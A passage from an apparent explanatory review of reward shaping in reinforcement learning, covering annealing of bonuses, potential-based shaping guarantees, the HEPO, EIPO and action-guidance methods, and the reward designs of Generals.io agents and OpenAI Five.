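The 2019 agents that trained with a model of a human player also had a schedule for changing partners. When the researchers paired untrained agents with this competent partner from the start, the agents in most kitchens let it earn all the reward. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy with the human model. In all four kitchens where they did this, the bonuses ended by the time the replacement was complete. The agents learned the basic skills while they had bonuses and a partner no better than themselves.

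### What can go wrong

When the reward changes, the agent's value estimates become out of date. Suppose an Overcooked agent has learned to expect 37 from each soup, made up of 17 in bonuses and 20 for the delivery. If the bonuses disappear at once, its estimate is 17 too high. If each update removes a tenth of the error, the error takes 22 updates to fall below a tenth of its original size. If the weight on the bonuses instead falls by 0.01 per update, the error never exceeds about 1.7.

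Until PPO's value estimates adjust to the reduced bonuses, even good actions turn out worse than predicted. This error would mostly add noise if it were the same for every action, but PPO also relies on its estimates for the states an action leads to, and these are most inflated where bonuses used to follow. The agent can therefore keep seeking out those states for a while after the bonuses are gone.

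Algorithms that reuse stored experience also risk training on rewards computed with old weights. Freitag and colleagues solved this by storing the task reward and the extra terms separately and combining them with the current weight at each update. When they deleted the stored experience at the switch instead, rewards varied more. Resetting the neural networks caused a temporary drop in performance. Final results were similar in each case, though the test covered only two tasks with two runs each.

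If the bonuses end before the agent can reach the task reward reliably, it can also lose skills it has already learned. Most batches of experience then contain no reward. Many PPO agents, including those of Jing and colleagues, have a small incentive to keep their choices random so that they continue exploring. When no other reward arrives, this incentive pushes the policy back towards random play. The linear Pommerman agent faced a related danger, since its exploration bonus was already fading while it still had a skill to learn.

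If the bonuses end too late, the agent keeps the behavior they encouraged, as in the earlier example of the long and short routes. A low learning rate makes that behavior even harder to change.

### Measured comparisons

Freitag and colleagues found that switching after 500,000 steps, after a million steps, or by one of the automatic rules worked about equally well. Switching after 250,000 steps gave worse results but still beat training on the full reward from the start.

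They also compared an instant change with linear and cosine transitions lasting 50,000 to 200,000 steps. The results were largely similar, though longer transitions had a slight tendency to do better. The researchers had expected the change to be fairly smooth because the task reward stays in place throughout. A game agent that loses its bonuses has a harder adjustment, since it may go from frequent rewards to a single one at the end.

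*AlphaSAGE* (2025) compared schedules for the extra rewards in a system that searches for formulas to predict stock returns. These rewards were for novelty and for a match between a formula's structure and its behaviour. Reducing them during training worked better than keeping them constant, but the shape of the decline hardly mattered. The resulting portfolios returned 7.62 per cent a year with a linear schedule and 7.56 per cent with an exponential one.

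*Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) trained a language model and gradually reduced the weight on guidance from a teacher model, rather than on a shaping reward. An adaptive schedule improved the average success rate by 6.2 per cent over a linear schedule, 7.6 per cent over a cosine schedule and 12.5 per cent over a sudden drop. The best horizon for the linear schedule differed between the three datasets, so a designer would have to search for it again on each new task.

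These results suggest that the length of the schedule usually matters more than its shape. However, the evidence for game bonuses is weak, because only the Pommerman comparison reduced a game bonus, and it used one run per schedule.

### When annealing keeps the guarantee

Annealing an ordinary bonus restores the original goal only when the bonus's weight reaches zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) introduces PIES, a method that accepts any bonus and gradually removes its influence. The paper also shows that an earlier method, which tried to convert any bonus into a changing potential, could alter the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that PIES guarantees an unchanged best policy only by the end of training.

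A potential-based bonus keeps its guarantee throughout training if the weight w stays fixed within each episode. Multiplying the bonus by w gives

w × [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] = γ[wΦ(s′)] − [wΦ(s)]

which is an ordinary potential-based bonus with the potential wΦ. The next episode can use a smaller w, which is again just a different potential. This also covers a weight that depends on the agent's performance, provided it changes only between episodes and the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.

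If the weight changes within an episode, the terms no longer cancel. Suppose A has a potential of 0, B has a potential of 10, and there is no discounting. The agent moves from A to B when the weight is 1 and back to A when the weight is 0.9. It gains 10 and then loses 9, so the agent can again earn a bonus by returning to where it started, as the circling bicycle did.

Bahrpeyma gives the correction, which uses the new weight for the state the agent enters and the old weight for the state it leaves:

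F = γ × w_new × Φ(s′) − w_old × Φ(s)

If the weight falls from 1 to 0.9 on the first move and to 0.8 on the second, the agent gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the way to B and loses 9 on the way back. This is a special case of a result by Devlin and Kudenko (2012), who let the potential depend on time. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) writes their form as F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t). The agent adds a state's potential on arriving and subtracts the same value on leaving, so everything cancels except the starting potential and a term for the end of the episode.

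Bahrpeyma sets out the conditions for this result:

- The shaping must leave the task's rules and its own reward unchanged.
- Each potential must be known when the agent uses it, so nobody can fill in the arrival value later from a revised potential.
- The conditions for a fixed potential still apply: bounded potentials in a task that never ends, and usually a final potential of zero in one that does.
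- If the potential depends on more than the state and the time, the guarantee applies to a larger problem that includes the additional information. A potential that changes within an episode according to the agent's own value estimates, for example, has no established guarantee for the original task.

None of the scheduled methods in Bahrpeyma's review uses the corrected form, but the resulting error is small if annealing is slow. If potentials are not negative, the leftover reward in an episode is at most the drop in the weight during that episode multiplied by the largest potential. The benchmark by Jing and colleagues runs 1,024 kitchens in parallel for 400 steps each, so one set of parallel episodes uses 409,600 training steps. With an annealing horizon of 60 million steps, the weight drops by only 0.7 per cent of its starting value in that time. If a designer annealed the bonus within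 one long episode, the error could be as large as the potential itself.

The guarantee is also harder to establish when the agent learns from stored experience. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a system that revises its potential during training, and cites Devlin and Kudenko's result as justification. Bahrpeyma could not confirm that the result applies, because the system also recalculates its stored rewards. Updating only the potential of the state the agent entered would break the cancellation. Updating the potentials of both the state it left and the state it entered would give a valid fixed-potential bonus at that moment, but the agent would then be solving a series of slightly different problems, which the theorem about time-dependent potentials does not cover.

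### Why a potential needs no annealing

In theory, a potential-based bonus that meets these conditions needs no annealing. It never changes the best policy, so removing it cannot improve that policy. Wiewiora's equivalence also implies that its influence in tabular Q-learning fades with experience, even without a schedule.

Removing the bonus suddenly can temporarily make the agent prefer a worse action. On the earlier three-step path, γ is 0.9 and the goal is worth 10. After full training with the bonus, the agent values stepping forward from the start at 11.1 and standing still there at 10.29. It values the starting state at 11.1 and the next state at 11. If the bonus is then removed, the next full update changes the value of stepping forward to 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 and that of standing still to 0.9 × 11.1 = 9.99. The agent now slightly prefers standing still, although the true values are 8.1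 for stepping forward and 7.29 for standing still. Further updates correct this error, and reducing the bonus gradually would make it smaller.

Yang acknowledges that the theory does not require annealing but argues that in a limited training run a strong potential can draw the agent towards states that the simulator does not reward. The cosine schedule does little to prevent this early on, because the weight stays close to 1 for the first quarter of the run. It helps more later, when it also reduces the distortion caused by the non-zero potential of the final layouts. The formula allows a minimum weight above zero, but in the capacitor runs the minimum is zero. The weight reaches zero only at the end of the 200 epochs, so no time is left to train the agent on the simulator's score alone.

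## Can an agent go beyond its heuristic without a hand-set schedule?

Annealing requires a designer to choose a horizon, a trigger or a formula before training starts. Some newer methods instead train two policies at the same time and use the gap between them to set the weight of the bonuses. An older method gives the bonuses to one agent and only the task reward to another. These methods have often done better than training on the heuristic or the task reward alone, but the designer still has to choose some settings for each of them.

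### A constraint in place of a schedule

In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) introduce Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO). It trains a policy π on the task and shaping rewards together, but requires it to do at least as well at the task as the heuristic policy π_H, which trains on the shaping reward alone. If J is a policy's expected return in task reward and H its expected return in shaping reward, the aim is to

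maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

The usual way to enforce such a constraint is to put a price on breaking it. The price α, called a Lagrange multiplier, is never negative, and it multiplies the gap between the two policies:

L = J(π) + H(π) + α × [J(π) − J(π_H)]

Training adjusts π to increase L and α to decrease it. Since J(π_H) does not depend on π, the policy effectively maximises (1 + α) × J(π) + H(π). At each step, the agent therefore receives its task reward multiplied by 1 + α, plus the shaping reward.

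The slope of L with respect to α is the gap in square brackets. Moving α down that slope with step size η gives the update

α ← α − η × [J(π) − J(π_H)]

If the agent does worse at the task than the heuristic policy, the gap is negative and α rises, which gives the task reward more weight. Once the agent does better than the heuristic policy, α falls back towards zero.

In the annealing example, the cautious builder earns 30 in bonuses and 20 in task reward per game, and the attacker earns 10 and 35. At α = 0, building is worth 50 and attacking 45. Suppose the agent is still a clumsy builder that earns only 15 in task reward, while the heuristic policy earns 20. With η at 0.01, this gap of 5 raises α by 0.05 per update. Attacking becomes the better policy when α passes 1/3, which takes seven updates. If the agent learns to build as well as the heuristic policy before then, α stops rising and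 the agent has no reason to switch to attacking.

A perfect learner would not need HEPO's constraint. The heuristic policy maximises only the shaping reward H, so no other policy earns more of it. Another policy can therefore match or beat the heuristic policy's total reward, J + H, only by earning at least as much task reward J. The policy that maximises J + H does this, so it always satisfies the constraint, and HEPO's ideal solution is the same as that of a fixed shaping weight of 1. In the example, this solution is the builder, although the attacker wins more games. Any advantage of HEPO must come from how it guides an agent that has not yet found its best policy.

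### Two policies, one batch of experience

Nobody knows in advance how well the heuristic policy will do, so HEPO trains it alongside the main policy. Each policy collects half of every batch, and both learn from the whole batch. HEPO therefore needs no more experience than ordinary PPO, although it has to store and update two policies.

When a policy learns from an action that the other policy chose, it weights the action by its own probability of choosing it divided by the other policy's probability. If the main policy would choose an action 30 per cent of the time and the heuristic policy chose it 20 per cent of the time, the main policy gives the action a weight of 1.5. PPO limits how far this ratio can influence an update, so two policies that behave very differently learn less from each other.

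HEPO estimates the gap in task performance from the same batch. It compares the results of the main policy's actions with what the heuristic policy's value function predicted, makes the reverse comparison, and averages the two. These estimates can be noisy, so Lee and colleagues use the median of the last eight and an optimiser that smooths the changes in α. They start α at zero.

### Results on 29 robot tasks

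The researchers tested HEPO on 9 tasks from the robot simulator IsaacGym and 20 tasks for a pair of simulated hands, such as opening doors and stacking blocks. The benchmarks supplied carefully engineered heuristic rewards. They ran each method five times on each task.

HEPO was the only method that did better than PPO trained on the heuristic reward alone. A HEPO run had a 62 per cent chance of scoring higher than a heuristic-only run, and the confidence interval lay above 50 per cent. This figure doesn't measure the size of the difference, so it indicates a fairly consistent advantage but not necessarily a large one.

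Agents trained on the sum of the task and heuristic rewards, with a fixed weight of 1, did slightly worse than agents trained on the heuristic alone. Agents trained on the task reward alone generally did even worse, and potential-based shaping did not improve on them. HuRL, which phases out the heuristic on a schedule, beat task-only training but not heuristic-only training.

Lee and colleagues varied the shaping weight on three of the tasks. The fixed sum was sensitive to the weight on all three, while HEPO performed well over a wide range. A designer with time to tune the weight for each task would presumably gain less from HEPO than the 29-task average suggests.

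Five of the benchmark's nine IsaacGym tasks are not sparse, because they give the task reward at every step, for example for a walking robot's progress or a helicopter's closeness to its target. Some of the heuristic rewards also include the task reward. For the four-legged "Ant", the heuristic is the robot's progress plus bonuses for staying alive, staying upright and facing the right way, minus energy costs. Adding the task reward therefore only doubles the weight on progress. This overlap helps explain why training on the heuristic alone was so hard to beat.

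HEPO also worked with a novelty bonus instead of a human heuristic. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, it took about 400 million frames to reach the score that PPO with the same bonus reached after 2 billion.

### Rewards written by students

Most designers don't have a reward that experts have refined for months. To test HEPO with rougher rewards, Lee and colleagues asked 12 graduate students, with varying experience of machine learning and robotics, to write rewards for a robot arm opening a cabinet drawer. Each student trained an agent, watched videos of it, studied its learning curves and revised the reward. One group used HEPO and the other used ordinary PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit the same algorithm. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all 12 final rewards.

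The scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and PPO with the benchmark's own heuristic gets 1. The averages below use the middle half of the runs.

| Method | Average score | Chance of beating heuristic-only PPO |
|---|---|---|
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |
| PPO on the student's reward alone | 0.44 | 50% |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |

HEPO did significantly better than PPO on 9 of the 12 rewards. On three of them, PPO's performance dropped even though the rewards contained much the same terms as the benchmark's, with different weights. For example, one student gave the penalty for large movements a weight of 1, where the benchmark used 7.5. Two other students got a sign wrong, so their rewards encouraged the arm to move away from the cabinet.

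The comparison did not test adding the task reward to each student's reward at a fixed weight. HEPO's agents received a reward for opening the drawer regardless of what the student had written, and the PPO agents did not. Some of the rise from 0.44 to 0.94 may come from that reward rather than from the constraint. HEPO did outperform the fixed sum on the 29-task benchmark, but the heuristics there were much better to begin with.

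HEPO's performance still depended on the quality of the heuristic. Across the 12 rewards, its average score had a correlation of 0.9 with the score of PPO trained on the same reward. This may be partly because the update rule changes α only when the two policies' task returns differ. If neither policy ever opens the drawer, both returns are zero, so the weights do not shift until the agent has some successes.

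### Which policy should the agent have to beat?

HEPO adapts Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), a method designed for novelty bonuses (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022, *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*). EIPO also trains two policies and adjusts a multiplier according to the gap between them. But its constraint requires the agent to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. Since that policy is unknown, EIPO substitutes a second policy trained on the task reward alone.

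In theory, EIPO's constraint is the stronger one because it requires the best possible task reward. In the strategy game, the builder falls short of that reward, so EIPO's ideal solution is the attacker.

On 61 Atari games, a novelty bonus with a fixed weight did no better than no bonus, with a 49 per cent chance of scoring higher than task-only training. EIPO, which adjusts the weight during training, had a 65 per cent chance of scoring higher than task-only training and a 59 per cent chance of scoring higher than a bonus whose weight fell on a fixed linear schedule. Under EIPO, the task reward gained weight over time in most games, much as it does under annealing. In some games the bonus gained weight instead, which cannot happen under a schedule that only reduces it. In *Carnival*, the score jumped late in training as the bonus gained weight.

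On the robot tasks, EIPO beat task-only training but not heuristic-only training. Lee and colleagues also ran HEPO on three of these tasks, replacing the heuristic policy with EIPO's reference policy, which is trained on the task reward alone. Performance dropped notably, sometimes below that of heuristic-only agents. A policy trained only on the task reward often learns very little on a hard task, so an agent can match it and still perform poorly. The heuristic policy sets a higher standard early in training, even though the ideal solution under its constraint is worse.

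EIPO also differs from HEPO by collecting data with one policy at a time, switching when its objective stops improving. When the researchers made HEPO alternate in a similar way, it did worse midway through training and never caught up. They suspect that a batch from only one policy differs too much from what the other would do.

### Does an unchanged optimum help?

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* argues that designers should aim for better task performance instead of policy invariance, the potential-based theorem's guarantee that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent trained with such a bonus may still do no better than one trained on the task reward alone, as happened to the potential-based agents in the paper's tests.

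The theorem is consistent with this. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls it "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement". Bahrpeyma cites 2023 work that found settings where potential-based shaping substantially impairs performance.

However, Lee, Hong and Agrawal also conclude that the invariance guarantee "rarely holds in practice", which does not follow from their results. To contradict the guarantee, they would have to show that shaping changed which policy is optimal, not just that an agent failed to find the best one in time.

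Their version of potential-based shaping was also weak, because it used the heuristic reward itself as the potential. For the Ant, much of that reward measures how fast the robot is moving towards its target. Used as a potential, this speed term rewards the robot only for speeding up. A robot running at a good steady speed gets almost no reward, or a slightly negative one after discounting. A designer starting from the theorem would more naturally base the potential on the distance to the target, which rewards progress directly. The Ant's heuristic also includes the energy cost of its actions, whereas the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state.

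Even a perfect potential can fail if it does not fit the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal value function as the potential for a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid. With this potential, every correct move has a shaped reward of zero and every wrong move has a negative one. An agent whose Q-values started at zero learned quickly, but agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 finds every action worse than expected, so it has to try all of them repeatedly. An agent that starts at −1 can find even a wrong move better than expected, and may keep repeating it.

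In this case, subtracting the table's starting value from the potential of every non-terminal state cancels the bad starting values, by Wiewiora's equivalence. It does not change which states the potential favours. In a second grid experiment with a reward only at the goal, Müller and Kudenko tried three starting values with several offsets. For each starting value, only the matching offset led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

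The offset can also matter for neural networks, even though they do not have a single starting value. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent receives a reward of -1 at each step. It solved the task reliably with only two of the offsets tested, and the better of the two cancelled this per-step penalty.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal report tuning the weight of their fixed sum but do not report tuning the scale or offset of the potential. Their results are good evidence that a designer should not simply turn an existing dense reward into a potential. They are weaker evidence about potentials that a designer builds for the purpose, such as the shortest-path potential that helped agents in the lava grid.

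### Letting the shaped agent act first

*Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) trains its main agent on only the sparse task reward and an auxiliary agent on a shaped reward. At first, the auxiliary agent chooses 95 per cent of the actions, which gives the main agent examples of success it could not have reached alone. The auxiliary agent's share later falls, usually to zero. Both agents learn from all the experience, using the same kind of probability ratio as HEPO.

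The main agent's reward never changes, so its value estimates do not become outdated as they do when a designer removes a bonus. Bahrpeyma explains that PIES, the earlier method that accepts any bonus, similarly leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice to choose actions.

Huang and Ontañón tested action guidance in µRTS, the small strategy game from the earlier experiment with permanent bonuses. In one task, the agent earned 1 for every combat unit it produced. In another, it played a full game against an opponent that moved mostly at random, and earned +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward for the full game gave 5 for a win but 7 for each combat unit, and smaller amounts for gathering resources, attacking and other steps.

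The two main variants differ in how long the auxiliary agent keeps choosing actions. With short guidance, its share of the actions starts to fall after 800,000 steps and reaches zero a million steps later. With long guidance, the decline starts after 2 million steps and lasts 7 million. A third variant stops the decline at equal shares, so both agents keep choosing actions. The researchers also tried skipping updates from batches in which an agent had received no reward. The table gives average scores over ten random seeds.

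| Training method | Combat units | Game against random enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Short guidance | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Short guidance, skipping empty batches | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Long guidance | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Long guidance, skipping empty batches | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Equal shares at the end | 9.67 | 0.40 |
| Equal shares, skipping empty batches | 9.36 | 0.30 |

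A score of 0.52 means wins outnumbered losses by 52 in every 100 games. The agents that reached this score almost always learned to attack early with their workers, which is an efficient way to beat a random enemy. The shaped agents learned many useful skills but were often slow to finish games. One had still not won after 6,000 ticks of game time, while a guided agent was close to winning after 440.

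The best result depends on skipping empty batches. Without skipping, long guidance scored 0.11, about the same as shaping alone. Skipping also made long guidance worse at producing combat units, and Huang and Ontañón call the evidence for skipping inconclusive. Results varied widely between seeds (0.52 ± 0.35), and the opponent was an easy one that acted nearly at random.

### Why longer guidance passed on old habits

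The combat-unit task shows a drawback of long guidance. The shaped agents gathered all the available resources before producing any units, probably because gathering was an easier way to earn reward. Agents with short guidance and skipping learned to gather and produce units at the same time. In one comparison, a guided agent had three combat units after 890 ticks, while a shaped agent needed 1,410. But agents with long guidance gathered everything first, like the shaped agents, although they had never received a reward for gathering.

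Huang and Ontañón suggest that more guidance helps the main agent find the sparse reward consistently but also biases how it does the task. In the long version, the auxiliary agent chooses more than half of the actions until about step 5.3 million, compared with 1.3 million in the short version. During this longer period, most of the successes that the main agent learns from come after long gathering. It rarely sees the result of producing a unit early, so it cannot learn that this is better. The learning rate also falls to zero over the run, which makes late changes harder.

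Short guidance avoided this habit, but it failed in the full game, where the main agent lost its guide before it could win. The best length of guidance therefore depends on the task. Action guidance replaces the reward schedule with a schedule for which agent acts, and a person still has to set that schedule.

### What the designer still has to choose

| Method | How the balance changes | What the designer supplies |
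|---|---|---|
| HEPO | The task reward gains weight when the agent trails the heuristic policy | Shaping reward, starting α, step size, smoothing |
| EIPO | The task reward gains weight when the agent trails a task-only policy | Bonus, starting α, step size |
| Action guidance | The auxiliary agent chooses fewer actions over time | Shaped reward, lengths of both periods, final share of actions |
| Potential-based shaping | No change needed in theory | Potential, including its scale and offset |

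HEPO seems to need the least tuning. Lee and colleagues used the same settings on all 29 tasks, and on three of them varying the starting value of α made little difference. Chen, Hong and colleagues likewise used one set of settings for EIPO on all 61 Atari games, but its gains were less consistent when they used a different novelty bonus. They could not tell whether that bonus was worse or needed different settings.

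Other methods learn the shaping weight directly. Some use two nested training loops, where the inner loop trains the policy on the shaped reward and the outer loop adjusts the weight to improve the task return. Bahrpeyma reports that these methods can exploit useful bonuses and ignore harmful ones, but that they need much more computation. In *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) train a small network to set a different weight for each state, so that large weighted bonuses tend to precede high task returns. They report faster and more stable learning than with fixed weights in several small grid worlds. Like HEPO, this method presumably needs some task reward before it can learn useful weights.

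*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) is closer to action guidance. Its algorithm trains several exploratory policies, each on a different bonus, then uses the task reward they find to improve a separate base policy.

HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the task's best policy, as its paper acknowledges. Bahrpeyma found a similar gap across 21 entries for methods that change their shaping during training. None both chose the shaping by its measured effect on task performance and kept the best policy exactly unchanged. The two properties are formally compatible. An algorithm might achieve both by learning only a potential, so that whatever it learns keeps the form the theorem requires.

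## Is shaping still needed when computing power is plentiful?

Shaping is not needed in at least one complex game, the strategy game Generals.io, where an agent reached the top of the public rankings with a reward only for winning or losing. But it trained far longer than an earlier agent that used shaping, and it needed another kind of human help to get started. When researchers have compared agents with and without shaping in games this complex, the agents with shaping learned faster.

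### Two agents for Generals.io

In Generals.io, two players move armies around a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player has a base, called the general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. Owning more land and castles makes an army grow faster. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total army and land.

In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained a network to imitate moves from 16,320 games with at least one strong human player. They then improved it through self-play with PPO and potential-based shaping. The potential compared the two players' land, armies and castles, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

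The shaped agent won 71.9 per cent of 2,000 games against an agent trained without shaping. The unshaped agent was the overly aggressive one mentioned earlier, while the shaped agent built up a material advantage and took fewer risks. Against the agent that had only imitated humans, however, the two did almost equally well, winning 73.6 and 68.8 per cent of games. Part of the shaped agent's success may therefore have come from countering one style of play.

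The final version also trained against the three versions before it. It trained for 36 hours on one GPU and ranked among the top 25 players.

The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* started from random play, with no human games to imitate and no shaping. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It trained for seven days on four GPUs and played about 40 billion turns, equivalent to 55 million average-length games. During two months on the public ladder, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

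The new agent also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent and lost the other to a connection failure. This does not show that the sparse reward is better, because the new agent also had a different network and far more training. The older simulator ran about 8,800 turns a second in the researchers' test on a 64-thread machine. At that speed, 36 hours of training would cover about 1.1 billion turns, less than 3 per cent of the new agent's total.

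### When only the reward differed

To isolate the effect of the reward, the researchers trained eight smaller agents on 18-by-18 maps, four with shaping and four without. The potential had one part for armies and one for land, each between −0.3 and 0.3. It reached its maximum of 0.6 when a player had 60 per cent more units and 30 per cent more land than the opponent. From there, a win added 0.4 and a loss subtracted 1.6. The total reward for a game that started level was still +1 or −1, but the player received some of it before the game ended.

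The shaped agents were behind on average for roughly the first seven hours. After 24 hours they led by about 150 Elo points and won 75 per cent of head-to-head games. After 48 hours they led by about 90 points and won 65 per cent.

After the shaped agents took the lead, the curves did not cross again before the experiment ended. The researchers hypothesise that the advantage would narrow further with more training, but they did not test this. Results at 48 hours varied widely across the four pairs of agents, each pair sharing a random seed. Two pairs were nearly level, with the shaped agent ahead by 2 points in one and behind by 1 in the other. In the remaining two, the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 points. The standard error of the average lead is about 55 points, so four pairs are too few to tell whether the lead was shrinking towards zero.

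Theory gives some reason to expect the gap to close, because a potential-based reward does not change which strategies are best. But the researchers did not train a shaped agent at full scale, so shaping might have produced a stronger champion, or an equally strong one in less than seven days.

### Starting close to the enemy

On a full-size map, the two bases are at least 17 steps apart. An untrained agent rarely captures the other base from that distance, and both players receive a reward of zero if the game reaches 2,048 turns. The researchers found that training directly on such maps was not effective.

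They therefore used a curriculum, a series of training stages of increasing difficulty. The bases were 2–6 steps apart in the first stage, then 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28. The agent advanced to the next stage when it won at least 60 per cent of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random.

The same idea would work in the corridor of ten junctions. The designer could start the agent at the last junction, where a guess succeeds half the time, and move the start back one junction whenever the agent has learned the correct turn. An idealised agent needs two episodes on average to learn each turn, so it learns all ten in about 20 episodes, whereas guessing from the entrance takes an average of 1,024 episodes to succeed once. The designer has to know which positions are close to the goal and be able to start the agent there, but does not have to know the correct turns.

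A curriculum does not change the reward, so it cannot reward the agent for the wrong thing, but it still relies on human knowledge about the task. The Generals.io agent also had hand-built memory, including a record of every castle and base it had seen and of the opponent's army and land totals over the last 512 turns.

All eight agents in the reward comparison used the curriculum, so the experiment measured what shaping adds to a curriculum but did not test whether shaping could replace one.

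### How OpenAI Five was paid

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy the ancient, a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions for each hero. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 after ten months of training with PPO and self-play.

OpenAI Five was trained with a dense reward, which *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes in full. The developers chose the rewards at the start of the project, using their knowledge of the game. Some rewards went to every hero on a team and others only to the hero concerned.

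| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Change in an ancient's health, over its full range | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking the strongest computer-controlled troops | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Team |
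| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Team |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | Hero |
| Each unit of gold spent without using the courier | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Each point of experience | 0.002 | Hero |
| Change in own health, over its full range | 2 | Hero |
| Change in own mana, the energy for spells, over its full range | 0.75 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
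| Striking the final blow on a minor unit | −0.16 | Hero |
| Killing a friendly minor unit to deny the enemy its gold | 0.15 | Hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | Hero |

The agent is penalized for kills, but a kill also brings gold and experience, which earn large rewards of their own. The penalty only reduces the total, and killing a minor unit still earns a net reward of about 0.4.

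Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantee does not apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after losing or spending that gold.

In one of three adjustments to the raw rewards, the team subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. If every hero on both sides gathers 1,000 gold, each earns a reward of 6 and has 6 subtracted, leaving zero. OpenAI (2018) explained that this prevents the agents from finding situations that benefit both sides, such as leaving each other alone to collect gold.

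The second adjustment concerned game time. Heroes become much more powerful during a game and collect rewards faster, so training would otherwise concentrate on the late game. The team multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(minutes played / 10)

Destroying a barracks earns a reward of 2.16 after 20 minutes and 0.6 after 45, while a win always earns 5. Without this reduction over time, destroying one barracks would earn more than winning.

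The last adjustment shared rewards within the team. If ρ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ) × ρ + τ × ρ̄

The "team spirit" τ is the fraction of each hero's reward that is split equally among the team's five heroes. Suppose one hero gathers 500 gold, worth 3, and the others earn nothing. At τ = 0.3, that hero receives 2.28 and each teammate 0.18. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.6. The researchers raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. A low value makes it clearer at first which hero's actions earned the reward, while a high value encourages heroes to act for the team. In small tests, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at the beginning, but those with τ = 0.5 soon overtook them.

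### Were the bonuses ever annealed?

The bonuses stayed in place until the end of training. Berner and colleagues mention only minor changes to them when new versions of the game came out, although the team did gradually change team spirit, the learning rate, the incentive for random exploration and the time horizon.

The team lengthened the time horizon, the delay after which a future reward keeps about 37 per cent of its value, from 60 seconds to 840. A win ten minutes away is worth about 0.0002 reward points with the shortest horizon and about 2.4 with the longest. The longer horizon shifts weight from immediate bonuses towards the win, much as annealing would, but it also raises the value of later bonuses.

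OpenAI Five reached the level of the best human players even though its dense reward was never removed, and the bonuses in that reward were not what stopped it from improving further. After the championship, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, with the same dense reward and about a fifth of the computing power. Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it. OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill level, apparently because the team had repeatedly modified its network during training to keep up with changes to the game and the software.

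The bonuses did hide at least one improvement. While investigating a fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero raised its win rate against the unmodified version to about 55 per cent. Berner and colleagues believe training missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same.

### Dota with only wins and losses

OpenAI had already tried a sparse reward in a one-on-one version of Dota. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than shaped agents usually did, and its progress partly levelled off midway through training. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, about the level of semi-professional players, while the best shaped agent reached 90.

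Berner and colleagues later ran a small-scale test in the five-player game, which has its own rating scale. Random play rates 0, a hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. A team rated 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins about 80 per cent of games. The agent trained with sparse rewards reached 155, which surprised the researchers, but it needed much more experience than the agent trained with shaped rewards. It played the opening less well and had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game, when the result is not far off.

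The agents also had different time horizons, 180 seconds for the shaped one and an hour for the sparse one. A win 45 minutes away keeps 47 per cent of its value with the longer horizon, but less than a millionth with the shorter one. The sparse agent therefore needed the longer horizon to learn anything about the opening. But a longer horizon also makes learning noisier, because the return after each action includes the effects of many more later events. Some of the slowdown may have come from the longer horizon and not from the missing bonuses.

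The test also stopped far short of the champion's scale, so it does not show whether a sparse agent would eventually catch up with the shaped one or level off below it. The one-on-one agent also plateaued without bonuses.

### A crystal with several right answers

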